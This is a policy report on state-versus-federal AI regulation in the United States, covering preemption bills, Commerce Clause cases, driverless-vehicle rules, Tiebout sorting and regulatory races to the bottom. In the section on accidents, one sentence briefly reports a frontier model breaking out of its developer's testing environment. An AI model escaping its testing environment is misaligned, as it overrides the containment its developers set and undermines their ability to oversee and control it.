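AI has also become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and a joint committee on AI, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). Schumer's spokesperson also promised comprehensive legislation. More than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). A new majority with that mandate will probably try to pass AI legislation.

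Enacting it is harder. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, the minority's power to keep debate open. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. He wants one federal standard, so he has little reason to sign a bill that lets California go further. Republicans cannot pass a ceiling without Democratic votes either. A deal would need both parties to accept less than they want. The FRONTIER Act, which three Democrats and three Republicans introduced, is the closest proposal so far, offering binding audits in return for a narrow ceiling. But Axios forecast in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework instead.

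### The case for each side

Supporters of a national rule say that the companies, the models and the worst dangers are the same in every state. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backs the FRONTIER Act, wants "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards, instead of a fifty-state patchwork". His Republican co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, says small firms should spend their time building technology instead of working through red tape. Trahan's office adds that the June draft would have had states help enforce the rule, so that a passive federal agency would not be "a single point of failure".

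The cost argument is strongest where state rules differ only in wording, because a company then pays lawyers twice for the same safety practice. It is weaker for small firms than Franklin suggests, because the frontier AI laws in California and New York put their heaviest duties on the largest developers.

Defenders of state authority say Congress keeps proposing to remove state protections before it has passed any of its own. Senator Markey's office (2025) argued that the defense-bill plan would keep states from responding to "the urgent risks posed by rapidly deployed AI systems". DeSantis and Sanders made a similar point about consumer protection in the absence of federal rules. The 200 legislators warned that a freeze would prevent them from acting while the technology was changing fast. Maloy supports the SAFE AI Act partly because it leaves room "for Utah and other states to set safeguards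 of their own".

If Congress passed strong rules, the absence of federal rules would no longer be an argument for state laws, but the argument that states act faster would remain. States can amend a law every year, while Congress has worked on preemption alone for eighteen months. The June draft's three-year expiry date was meant to address this by forcing Congress to return to the subject. But Congress often misses such deadlines, and it is uncertain whether it would have renewed the freeze, replaced it or let it lapse.

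### What the courts will allow

While Congress is stuck, a company or the Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state rule under the dormant Commerce Clause. Trump's December order named this as a ground for suing. A state law that favours local firms over outsiders rarely survives. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court strikes down a law that treats them alike only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

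*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made the doctrine harder to use against the states. California imports nearly all its pork, so most of the cost of its voters' ban on pork from tightly confined pigs fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against them but argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule, because many ordinary state laws affect business elsewhere. The producers' second argument, that the burden was excessive under *Pike*, lost 5 to 4.

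The second vote offers AI companies some hope. Six justices thought courts should keep weighing burdens against benefits even when a law does not discriminate. Five thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, still voted for California because she believed judges could not compare farmers' costs with voters' moral objections to cruelty. A developer that could show high costs and a trivial safety benefit might persuade her, because safety benefits are easier to measure than moral ones.

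Most state AI rules look fairly secure under this case. Colorado's hiring law covers jobs in Colorado, and a company that wants to avoid it can hire elsewhere. SB 53 may raise a developer's costs everywhere, but the pork law did the same to pork producers. Tennessee's training felony is more exposed, because the justices distinguished the pork law from one that directly regulates transactions in other states between people with no connection to the regulating state. Prosecuting a Californian for training a model that no Tennessean had used would come close to that. Colorado's exemption for local health-care providers is also vulnerable, because a court may decide that it favours local firms.

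The courts will therefore slowly remove some outliers and leave the other differences in place. Congress can remove any of the differences, because its power over interstate commerce lets it permit or forbid state rules that affect that commerce.

### Cars and trucks

Congress has also failed to settle the rules for driverless vehicles, though it has been trying for longer. In 2017 the House passed a SELF DRIVE Act that would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles, but left them in charge of registration, insurance, liability and traffic law. The bill died in the Senate. A new SELF DRIVE Act passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026.

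The effect of any such bill on the states depends heavily on Title 49, which already prevents states from departing from federal performance standards. If federal regulators adopted a standard for how well an automated system must detect pedestrians, states could not set a different one, even if Congress wrote no new preemption clause. States would mostly keep their power to require insurance or issue deployment permits, unless they used a permit to impose their own performance test.

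The case for a uniform rule is stronger for trucks than for robotaxis. A robotaxi company can do good business inside one metropolitan area, but a driverless truck that may operate in Texas and not in the next state needs a human driver from the border. The BUILD America 250 Act, a bill to renew federal highway programmes, includes provisions on driverless trucking. The old highway law lapsed on 30 September 2026, before Congress had replaced it. Every state wants highway money, so a trucking provision is more likely to pass in a highway bill than by itself, but unrelated disputes over roads and fuel taxes can also stall it there.

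Any bill that this Congress has not enacted by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must start again. The driverless-vehicle bill passed its subcommittee by one vote under a Republican majority, and the next House will be less favorable to it, though driverless vehicles have had supporters in both parties.

### What pulls the states together and apart

States often converge without Congress because copying a technical statute is easier than drafting one. New York took most of its final frontier law from California's, and the American Enterprise Institute found the same core duties in Illinois's. The uniform act on automated vehicles also gives states a text to copy. Companies encourage copying when they find the original tolerable, since complying with one familiar law in ten states costs less than complying with ten different ones. They also lobby to weaken the original, as they did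 in Colorado, which may make the copies weaker too.

Party control is less of an obstacle to this than one might expect. Republican and Democratic states passed companion-chatbot laws in similar numbers in the first half of 2026. The disagreement over preemption is mostly between Washington and the states. For example, 98 Republican state legislators signed the June letter against a draft that a Republican congressman co-wrote. Party matters more for the content of some laws, such as Colorado's on discrimination, which few Republican legislatures are likely to copy.

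Unions make state rules diverge because their influence varies widely by state. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, have backed bills to require a person in the cab of heavy automated trucks. California's legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In a state with few unionized drivers, such a bill would be unlikely to reach the governor.

Accidents can widen or narrow the differences between states. A crash or a suicide usually happens in a particular place, and the legislators who represent it respond first, so neighbouring states can end up with different rules by chance. Frontier-model incidents have instead pushed towards a national rule. In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, supported the FRONTIER Act by citing a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, an incident with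 no obvious link to any one state.

### Which rules will still differ in 2029

The differences are most likely to shrink in rules on model development. Congress has perhaps a two-in-five chance of enacting binding rules for frontier developers by January 2029, and most versions that both parties and Trump could accept include a narrow limit on how strict state rules about catastrophic risk can be. If Congress fails, more states will probably copy California and Illinois, and the remaining differences will concern reporting deadlines, fees and audits. Unusual laws such as Tennessee's may last for years before a court rules on them.

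**Use in licensed professions.** State rules on AI in licensed professions will almost certainly continue to differ. States have licensed doctors for over a century, and both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act left their power over the professions intact. Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies relies on a medical licensing statute that a law aimed at AI development would not affect. More states may ban therapy chatbots or require a doctor to review insurers' denials, which would make the rules more uniform, but others will choose to let the same software operate, perhaps under a regulatory sandbox. Only a broad federal override, like the one the Senate rejected in 2025, could change this quickly.

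**Vehicles.** Federal regulators will probably take over the technical standards for self-driving vehicles gradually, since under Title 49 each new federal standard already prevents states from setting a stricter one. States will probably still differ in 2029 on permits, insurance, reporting and whether a truck needs a person on board. Congress is more likely to settle the rules for trucks than for taxis, because differing truck rules raise the cost of freight that passes through several states.

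Congress has shown little interest in who controls curbs and bus lanes, and the pressure on cities comes from their state governments. Texas has overridden local AI rules, and Tennessee and Utah have barred cities from regulating driverless cars. If more states do the same, city rules will become more alike within each state but will still differ between states. A city that loses its power over permits can still decide where to put loading zones, and that may be the local rule that matters most to a robotaxi company.

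## What does the Tiebout model predict, and does it fit AI agents?

Tiebout sorting, the idea that people move to the places that suit them, comes from a 1956 article by the economist Charles Tiebout. If rules for AI agents worked as his model predicts, cautious people would gather under strict rules and people keen on AI agents under loose ones, so divergence would need little further defence. The model fits driverless taxis poorly because few people move because of a single rule. It hardly fits remote software agents at all, because they can also reach users wherever they live.

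### Voting by moving

Tiebout was responding to a problem with public goods, such as national defence, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. A baker learns what bread is worth to customers because those who won't pay get no bread. A government can't learn what defence is worth to taxpayers that way, because people who understate its value to them get the same protection and may pay less tax. The economists Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave had concluded for this reason that no market-like process could set the right level of spending.

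Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, accepted this for national spending but not for local spending, which then exceeded national spending outside defence. A family moving to the suburbs may choose a town that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer may choose one with a municipal course. Their choices reveal which services they want and are willing to pay taxes for. A town can keep a fixed mix of services and taxes without finding out what people want, because the people who like that mix will move there.

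The argument rests on seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely and go to the community that best fits their preferences, which do not change.
2. They know how communities differ in taxes and services, and they react to the differences.
3. They have many communities to choose from.
4. Jobs do not tie them to a place. Tiebout supposed that everyone lives on dividends.
5. No community's services help or harm people in another community.
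6. Each mix of services has a best community size, the population at which it costs least per resident.
7. Communities below their best size try to attract residents, those above it try to lose some, and those at it try to stay there.

Tiebout illustrated the sixth assumption with a town of 13,000 people that wants 500 yards of beach and has 600. The town cannot double its population, because 26,000 people would want 1,000 yards. Some such limit has to exist, or nothing would determine how many communities there should be.

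Under these assumptions, people move until each town has roughly the services its residents want. Total demand for local public goods then comes close to what it would be if people had to state their preferences truthfully. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2006) compares this to the first welfare theorem, the result that ideal competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. Wasteful local governments lose residents, just as inefficient firms lose customers, and new towns can form to serve people whom no existing town satisfies.

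Tiebout conceded that when a favourite town is full, latecomers must settle for a substitute. To match a perfect market, his model would need an unlimited number of towns, perhaps one per person, which he did not think was realistic. He also noted that the argument applied to state governments "with less force", which matters for AI agents because states make most of the rules.

### A rule for two towns

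A rule on AI agents resembles a local public good because it applies to everyone in the town. Suppose 200 people must decide whether to allow street agents (delivery robots and driverless cars). Half are keen and would each gain $90 a year from the agents, while the other half are cautious and would each gain $20. Everyone in a place with agents also bears $50 a year in harm from crashes, noise and blocked pavements. Allowing the agents would leave each keen resident $40 a year better off and each cautious resident $30 a year worse off.

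| Arrangement | Keen residents | Cautious residents | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permit for everyone | +$4,000 | −$3,000 | $1,000 |
| One ban for everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Two sorted towns; the keen one permits, the cautious one bans | +$4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| The same two towns, with a $45 spillover | +$4,000 | −$4,500 | −$500 |

Allowing AI agents everywhere leaves residents $1,000 better off in total than banning them everywhere, because the people who want agents gain $4,000 and the people who are wary of them lose $3,000. If the two groups live in separate towns and each town makes its own rule, the total gain rises to $4,000 and nobody is worse off than under a ban.

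The gain from two rules is an instance of the decentralisation theorem, which the economist Wallace Oates published in 1972. Write B₁(x) for the first town's total net benefit under rule x, and B₂(x) for the second town's. Then:

max [B₁(x) + B₂(x)] ≤ max B₁(x) + max B₂(x)

The left side is the most the two towns can get in total under one shared rule, and the right side is their total when each picks its own best rule. In the example, $1,000 is less than $4,000 plus $0. Local choice is never worse, and the two sides are equal if both towns want the same rule. *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (Lipatov and Weichenrieder, 2016) gives the conditions for this result as no spillovers and no economies of scale, which are savings from doing a job once for many places.

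Oates's theorem doesn't require anyone to move, only that people in different places want different things. In principle, a central government could do as well as local governments by permitting agents in one town and banning them in another. But Forum of Federations' *Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* points out that a central agency has trouble finding out what people want in each place.

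If the keen town's agents cross the boundary and cost each cautious resident $45 a year despite the cautious town's ban, the cautious residents lose $4,500 in total. The overall total falls to minus $500, worse than under either uniform rule. The keen town still permits the agents, because its own residents gain $4,000 and bear none of the spillover. Tiebout knew that his model left out such spillovers. He wrote that a town benefits when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour polices badly, and he thought that large effects of this kind might justify joint government of some services. *Optimal fiscal federalism* describes Oates's approach as a balance between the uniformity that central governments impose and local governments' neglect of effects across the border. *On the optimal allocation of responsibilities* (2025) cites later work that favours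 central control where spillovers are pervasive.

Spillovers can also end the divergence. The ban now spares each cautious resident only $5 of the $50 harm and costs her the $20 benefit, so she loses $45. If the harm stays at $50 once her own town has agents, lifting the ban would cut her loss to $30. Both towns would then permit agents, the total would return to $1,000, and there would be no town without agents left for comparison.

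Moving costs can undo the gains too. Suppose each town starts with fifty keen and fifty cautious residents, and one town permits agents while the other bans them. If nobody moves, the total is $500 a year, half of what permitting agents in both towns would yield. Staying put costs a cautious resident of the permitting town $30 a year and a keen resident of the banning town $40, and each will move only if moving costs less than that. If moving costs $35 a year, only the keen move, and the total after moving costs is $750, still less than permitting agents in both towns would yield.

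Real moving costs are far higher. A $3,000 move, spread over ten years, comes to $300 a year, not counting the job, school and friends the mover leaves behind. Someone who cannot drive might value driverless taxis at thousands of dollars a year and move anyway. Most people probably have much less to gain.

Even free movement does not guarantee a good result. Suppose both towns are still mixed and each picks the rule with the highest total benefit for its residents. Both permit, since the fifty keen residents together gain $2,000 and the fifty cautious ones together lose $1,500. Nobody can do better by moving, because the towns have the same rule, so the combined total stays at $1,000 when $4,000 is possible. A new town with a ban would solve the problem, but new towns are uncommon, and no state has joined the union since 1959.

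Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, built a rigorous version of the theory in which a stable, efficient outcome exists only under special assumptions that make local public goods "essentially private". School lunches are close to private in this sense, since feeding twice as many children costs about twice as much. A rule on street agents is not, because writing one for a million people costs a council about as much as writing one for 10,000. Stiglitz (1982), in *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout*, also found that efficiency required "fairly restrictive" assumptions. Boadway and Tremblay (2010) call the Tiebout model "far from compelling", both as a description of how federations work and as a guide to designing them.

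### Do people move for local conditions?

The model could still be roughly right in practice if people do choose homes by local conditions. The best-known early test is Oates (1969), *The Effects of Property Taxes and Local Public Spending on Property Values*, which compared house prices in 53 communities in north-eastern New Jersey. If high taxes put buyers off and good schools attract them, prices should reflect both. After allowing for access to New York and the quality of the housing, Oates found that prices were lower where property tax rates were higher, and higher where schools spent more per pupil. In his estimates, a tax increase that paid for better schools left prices roughly unchanged.

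Prices are indirect evidence because they do not show how many people moved or where they came from. Baicker, Clemens and Singhal report that many later studies found the same kind of price effect but differed widely on its size, and they call the evidence for the model's main predictions mixed. *The Effect of Property Taxes on Location Decisions* describes another difficulty in studying whether taxes make people move. A town's tax rate affects the services it can provide, so a researcher who sees people arriving in a high-tax town cannot easily tell what attracted them.

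In *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, Banzhaf and Walsh (2008) measured population instead. They covered urban California with 25,166 circles, each half a mile across, because census boundaries change and can hide what happens on a few streets. They found the circles near polluting plants using the federal Toxics Release Inventory, in which plants report their emissions of hazardous chemicals. Around 1990, about 10% of the circles were near such a plant. By 2000, 4% of all circles had lost their exposure and 1% had gained some.

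Banzhaf and Walsh compared population changes in exposed and unexposed circles. In some versions, they compared only circles in the same school district or postal code, so that a local boom or slump would affect both groups alike. Circles exposed from the start lost 10 to 16% of their population relative to the others. Newly exposed circles lost 5 to 9%, and circles whose exposure ended gained 5 to 7%.

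Those figures give a nearly empty circle the same weight as a crowded one. When Banzhaf and Walsh weighted the circles by population, the loss from long-standing exposure shrank to between 3 and 5%, and the gain when exposure ended was about 3%. All but one of the weighted estimates for new exposure were too small to distinguish from zero. So the average person responded much less than the unweighted figures suggest.

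This is good evidence that some people respond to what is near their homes, but weaker evidence that they choose where to live based on local rules. A household could leave one of these circles without leaving its city, and it was reacting to a plant it could see, smell or read about, regardless of local law. Banzhaf and Walsh expected most such moves to stay within a metropolitan area, because jobs and family keep people there.

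They also found that average household income grew by roughly $2,000 to $3,000 less in the circles with long-standing exposure, though this result was weaker after weighting. Richer people can more easily avoid a nuisance. If residents came to see driverless cars as a nuisance, the towns that allowed them might fill with people who could not afford to live elsewhere, and a council could mistake their presence for approval.

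### How fast could Americans sort?

In 2024, 11.8% of Americans changed homes, the lowest share since at least 2010, according to *Household Mobility Reaches Record Low in 2024* (2025), an analysis of Census Bureau data. About 5.9% moved within their county, 3.0% to another county in the same state, and only 2.1% to another state. The number of people moving between states fell from 8.23 million in 2022 to 7.13 million in 2024, according to the University of Arizona's *Which States Are Americans Choosing in 2024?* (2026).

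These rates limit how fast people could sort themselves by state rules. If half the people in every state preferred the kind of rule that some other state has, sorting them all would take about 24 years, even if every interstate mover were one of them and moved for that reason. The rules can change well before then, as when Colorado replaced its first AI law after two years.

Most people move for reasons other than AI rules. Axios' *Fewer people are moving* (2025) lists housing costs, climate and jobs as the usual motives for longer moves. If one in a hundred interstate movers chose a state for its AI rules, they would number about 71,000 a year in a country of more than 330 million.

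Migration flows alone are weak evidence of why people move. About 77,200 people moved from California to Texas in 2024 and 45,400 moved the other way, according to USAFacts' *What states are people moving to and from?* Tiebout sorting would produce this two-way traffic, since people with opposite tastes would move in opposite directions, but so would people changing jobs or rejoining relatives.

People change cities much more often than states. According to a count by the property site Point2Homes, reported by Axios, more than 71% of people who moved in 2024 went to a different city. That is about 8% of the population, so people could sort among cities roughly four times as fast as among states. But states leave cities so little power over AI agents that the places people can most easily choose between often have the same rule.

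### The seven assumptions for a taxi and a software agent

A driverless taxi meets two of Tiebout's assumptions reasonably well, but a remote software agent, such as one that books travel or gives health advice online, meets none.

| Assumption | Driverless taxi | Remote software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Free movement, fixed preferences | Fails between states; partly holds between nearby cities | Fails |
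| Full knowledge | Fails on safety | Fails |
| Many communities | Fails for states; partly holds for cities | Fails |
| No ties to jobs | Fails | Fails for most people |
| No spillovers | Mostly holds | Fails |
| A best community size | Roughly holds | Fails |
| Communities seek their best size | Fails | Fails |

Someone who dislikes driverless taxis may be able to move to the next town but will seldom move to the next state. Preferences are also likely to change. A resident who leaves when the taxis arrive may change her mind after three years without a serious crash, and a supporter may turn against them after being hit by one. Moving does little for someone who uses a software agent. It may change which state's law protects the user, but the same agents are usually available in the new place, and a user who wants one that her state restricts can often get a similar one without moving.

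People can see whether driverless taxis are on their streets, but few know what a permit requires. The Tiebout model may still hold if a few people are well informed. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that the minority who compare towns before moving put pressure on local governments, and that everyone else benefits.

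But even the best-informed movers may not know how dangerous agents are. The two-town example assumed a harm of $50 a year. If the harm were $10, the cautious residents would also be better off with agents, and permitting agents everywhere would yield $9,000. If it were $95, even the keen residents would lose. Tiebout's model assumes that people already know how large the harm is, which is what safety learning is supposed to find out. People know even less about software agents, since they may not realise that one is involved.

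Each state offers a whole package of policies, so someone who likes a state's rules on agents may dislike its taxes or schools. Fifty states are also too few to match everyone's preferences. Six yes-or-no questions alone have 64 possible combinations of answers, so some people would find no state that matched them on all six. Thousands of cities would offer far more choice if states let them write their own rules. For software, the useful choice is between providers, because a person can pick a cautious agent or a bold one without leaving home. This works better than moving if the harm falls only on the user.

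Tiebout assumed that residents live on dividends, so they can move to places whose rules they like, but most people have to live near work. A taxi driver's income also depends on the rules for driverless taxis, so he might leave a town that permits them in order to keep working, whatever he thinks of their safety. Remote workers come closest to Tiebout's assumption, but some rules, such as Colorado's on hiring, are tied to the job, so a worker can benefit from them without moving.

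Most harm from a driverless taxi happens where it drives, so little of it spills over to other cities unless many cars cross the boundary. The main spillover is a benefit: a city that permits taxis and keeps good crash records helps every other city judge them. A council that counts only its own residents' gains will tend to spend too little on those records. Software agents can cause harm almost anywhere. An agent operating legally from one state can mislead customers in the other forty-nine, and a state's own ban does little to protect its residents from agents operating elsewhere.

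Curb space and road capacity limit the number of taxis much as the beach limited Tiebout's town. But a taxi company also spreads the cost of its depots, maps and support staff over its riders, so its cost per rider is probably lowest when it serves a metropolitan area rather than a single suburb. Software agents have no such limit. Users in Ohio take up no street space in Nevada, and the cost per user does not start to rise when a state reaches a certain population, so Tiebout's argument gives no reason for users to divide into many communities.

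Towns do not pick rules on agents to reach a target population. Tiebout admitted that no sensible alderman would say the city was too big. Councils considering driverless taxis have other concerns, such as congestion, access for disabled people and drivers' jobs. Governments often compete for firms, sometimes by relaxing rules. A software provider wants as many users as it can get in every state.

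Oates offers the better case for local rules on driverless taxis because his theorem does not require people to move. Residents of a dense old city and a spread-out new one may want different rules on where taxis stop, which streets they use and at what hours. Those effects are local, so cities are well placed to decide. But the same driving software runs in many cities, and if each city tested how well it avoids pedestrians, they would repeat the same work. On Oates's reasoning, a state or federal regulator should test the software and cities should manage the streets, which is close to the present division of authority where states let cities act. Remote agents fail both of his conditions for local rules, which favours a common rule for them, provided that the higher government writes a good one.

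*On the optimal allocation of responsibilities* notes that classic work on this subject, including Oates's, also assumes that officials act for their residents' benefit. But an official who wants a company's offices and tax payments may accept a weaker rule than residents would choose.

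## Do governments weaken safety rules to attract firms?

State governments sometimes go easier on firms to compete with other states. The best evidence comes from pollution control, where it points more to weaker enforcement than to weaker statutes. Evidence about AI is much thinner. Developers often warn that strict rules will drive them away, but many state rules on AI apply regardless of where a developer has its offices, so developers could not avoid those rules by moving.

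### A game between two states

Suppose two neighbouring states each choose a strict or a lax safety rule for the same industry. The scores below stand for each state's overall well-being, counting jobs, tax revenue and harm to residents.

| | State B strict | State B lax |
|---|---|---|
| State A strict | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| State A lax | A 12, B 6 | A 7, B 7 |

If B is strict, A gets 12 by going lax and 10 by staying strict. If B is lax, A gets 7 by going lax and 6 by staying strict. A therefore does better by going lax whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both go lax and get 7 each, though they would have gotten 10 each by both staying strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest form of the race to the bottom. Revesz (1997) criticizes the race-to-the-bottom argument in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* and calls it one of the two most common arguments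 for federal control of pollution, along with spillovers.

A lax rule does 3 points of harm to a state's own residents, so two lax states score 10 − 3 = 7 each. If only one state is lax, it also gains 5 from firms that move in or expand, so it scores 10 − 3 + 5 = 12. The strict state loses 4 as business leaves, so it scores 10 − 4 = 6. The first state goes lax because the 5 points it gains from business exceed the 3 points of harm. The second follows because the same 3 points of harm are less than the 4 points it would lose by staying strict.

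Small changes to these numbers stop the race. If so few firms responded that the lone lax state gained only 2, it would end up with 9 and do better to stay strict. The same happens if the harm is 6. If the strict rule did more harm than good, so that dropping it left residents 1 point better off, two lax states would get 11 each and competition would have removed a bad rule. An observer would still see two states loosening their rules to win business. Whether loosening leaves people worse off depends on what the rule achieved, and nobody has measured that for most AI rules.

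States also face each other year after year. Suppose each stays strict as long as the other does, and otherwise goes lax for good. Going lax then gains a state 2 points this year and costs it 3 in every later year. If *d* is the weight it gives next year's score relative to this year's, staying strict is worthwhile when:

10 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 12 + 7*d* / (1 − *d*)

This works out to *d* ≥ 0.4, so even fairly impatient governments could stay strict. But a governor facing an autumn election may care very little about next year, and with fifty states it is hard to tell which one loosened its rules first.

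### When competition produces good rules

The game assumes that a firm is worth more to a state than the harm it brings. In *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, Oates and Schwab (1988) modeled states that compete just as hard but don't race to the bottom. Each state wants investment because it raises local wages, and sets a tax on capital and a standard for environmental quality. The residents who earn the wages also live with the pollution. If they all have the same interests, the majority votes for no tax on capital, and for a standard at which a slightly cleaner environment is worth exactly what it costs.

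The result changes if the state also depends on taxing capital. Suppose a looser standard would attract a factory that adds $8 million to wages and does $9 million of damage to residents each year. Voters who count both will turn it down. If the factory would also pay $2 million a year in tax beyond the cost of serving it, the state gains $10 million and accepts. But the $2 million is no gain to the country, because another state would have collected it. California has a similar stake in AI companies, since its budget relies heavily on income tax from high earners. Oates and Schwab also found distortions when residents' interests differ, for example when a majority who get jobs at the factory can outvote a minority who get only the pollution.

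*Environmental Federalism* (Millimet, 2013), a survey of this research, lists the model's other assumptions. States must be numerous and small, their choices must not affect one another's residents, and governments must know what serves their own residents and pursue it. The last assumption is hard to defend for AI agents. A state that doesn't know how often a health chatbot gives dangerous advice can set its standard too low or too high even without pressure from other states.

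Competition can also make rules too strict. In *Noncooperative Equilibria in Regional Environmental Policies When Plant Locations are Endogenous*, Markusen, Morey and Olewiler (1992) modelled two regions and one polluting firm, which could run a plant in each region, supply both from one plant, or close. When residents dislike the pollution only moderately, the regions usually undercut each other's pollution taxes to keep the plant. When residents strongly dislike it, each region wants the other to host the plant, and both raise their taxes until the firm closes.

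Suppose the firm's product is worth 10 to each of two regions, and its plant does 12 worth of damage to the region that hosts it. One plant would leave the regions 8 better off in total. But the host would lose 2 while its neighbour gained 10, so neither will take the plant and both get nothing. Local resistance to data centers is partly similar. A city that pauses construction keeps its access to AI agents, because they can run on servers elsewhere, but if every city did the same there would be nowhere to put the servers.

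In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, Oates (2001) reviewed the many models that followed and judged the theory inconclusive. He thought the size of the distortion mattered most, since a race to the bottom might turn out to be "very short and inconsequential". He also warned that the likely remedy, a uniform national standard, has its own drawbacks.

### Do firms respond to rules?

A race to weaken rules can start only if firms respond to rules, or if officials believe they do. Early American studies found little response. Millimet's survey gives two reasons to distrust these studies. They measured the strictness of rules badly, and they could not separate the effect of a rule from other things that draw industry to a place. A state may adopt strict rules because it has a lot of industry, which makes it look as if the rules don't deter firms.

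Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, avoided much of this problem by using the Clean Air Act. From the early 1970s the federal government set limits on four air pollutants. In a county that exceeded one of the limits, only plants that emitted that pollutant faced tougher rules. Greenstone used 1.75 million plant records from 1967 to 1987 to compare polluting plants with clean ones in the same county, and the same plant under tougher and looser rules. A local recession would hit both kinds of plant, so he would not mistake it for an effect of the rules.

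Between 1972 and 1987, the counties under tougher rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries compared with other counties, or about 3.4% of all manufacturing employment. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 118,000 to 1,065,000 jobs. Greenstone also estimated losses of $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output, but in his most demanding calculation the confidence intervals for both include zero.

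The job figure may also count some losses twice. If 100 jobs move from a strict county to a lenient one, the first loses 100 and the second gains 100, so the gap between them grows by 200. If every job had moved this way, the strict counties would have lost only half the estimate and the country would have lost no jobs. Greenstone doubted that they all moved, because steel and paper mills are expensive to relocate and a lenient county might become strict. Plants that stayed open also grew more slowly under the tougher rules, so some firms responded without relocating.

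*Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy* (Cropper, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a job loss close to Greenstone's figure but dated it later. Before 1978, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged whole regions rather than single counties, while Greenstone had inferred each county's early status from pollution readings. Using the official designations, the study found no significant effect on jobs between 1969 and 1976, and a loss of about 500,000 jobs between 1978 and 1988.

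By then, Congress had required large new plants in counties over the limit to use the cleanest equipment and to offset their emissions with cuts elsewhere. The EPA had also begun to judge counties one by one, which cut the number over the limit for airborne particles from 2,069 to 433 and gave firms far more places with looser rules. The tougher rules worked, since particle levels fell further in the counties that had them than in the others.

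These results suggest that few AI firms will move because of a rule that costs little or applies nearly everywhere. Colorado's notices to rejected job applicants cost far less than new equipment for a smelter. But a software team is also much easier to move than a smelter, so we can't infer from these studies how expensive a rule would have to be before an AI developer left.

### Do states then loosen their rules?

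The counties Greenstone studied could not win plants back by relaxing the federal rules, because Congress had set them. To find out whether governments loosen rules to attract firms, researchers have looked at periods and tasks in which states had more freedom.

Before 1970, air pollution was mainly a state and local matter. Greenstone writes that few states then found it in their interest to regulate polluters strictly. Oates read the record more favourably. Particle emissions had been falling since the late 1940s, about 82 local programmes against air pollution existed by 1956, and California set limits on vehicle emissions in 1967. But emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide kept growing, perhaps because voters can see soot but not carbon monoxide. If so, states may be firmer about a driverless taxi that blocks a fire engine than about a chatbot whose bad advice goes unnoticed.

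Another test came in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration cut the EPA's budget and federal grants and left more decisions to states. In a 2003 study, Millimet used data from before the change to predict nitrogen oxide and sulphur dioxide emissions and industry spending on pollution control, then compared the predictions with what happened. Oates, who reviewed an early version, reports that spending was significantly higher than predicted, which fits a race to the top. He also describes a study of the same years by List and Gerking, which found no general decline in environmental quality or in spending.

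This evidence is weaker than it looks. Decentralisation reached every state at once, so there was no unaffected state to compare with, and anything else that raised spending in the 1980s could be mistaken for its effect. Federal limits on air pollution also stayed in force, so states were not free to abandon them.

A race to the bottom should produce a more specific pattern, in which a state loosens when its rivals are laxer but doesn't tighten when they are stricter. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) looked for that pattern in states' enforcement of federal law on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. He estimated how each state's enforcement responded to enforcement in the states it competed with for investment. States loosened when their competitors were laxer, but they also tightened when their competitors were stricter. In *Assessing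 State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007), Konisky tested whether states with small, slow-growing or heavily polluting economies were more prone to race. Only the size of the economy seemed to matter, and its effect was modest.

Other studies from those years disagreed with each other. Fredriksson and Millimet found that states spent more on pollution control when their neighbours were stricter, but did not respond to laxer neighbours. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found the opposite for surface mining. States eased their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors', but did not tighten it when it was weaker.

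*The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, a later study by Konisky and Woods, examined 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution. This time the race-to-the-bottom pattern appeared in both, and in mining it was stronger under Republican presidents. The study deserves more weight than Konisky's first one because it covers more than twice as many years, but it measures how hard states enforced the rules, not how much harm followed.

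Spending and enforcement may have moved differently because enforcement is harder for voters to see. Repealing a safety law takes a public vote, but an agency can cut inspections without announcing it. Governments could weaken AI laws the same way. Colorado, for example, could please companies by never expanding the part-time post that enforces its new AI law.

Weak enforcement does not prove that a state is competing with other governments. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models AI users, developers and regulators with no rival government. In the model, regulators who earned nothing extra for catching unsafe developers always did better by cutting corners on enforcement.

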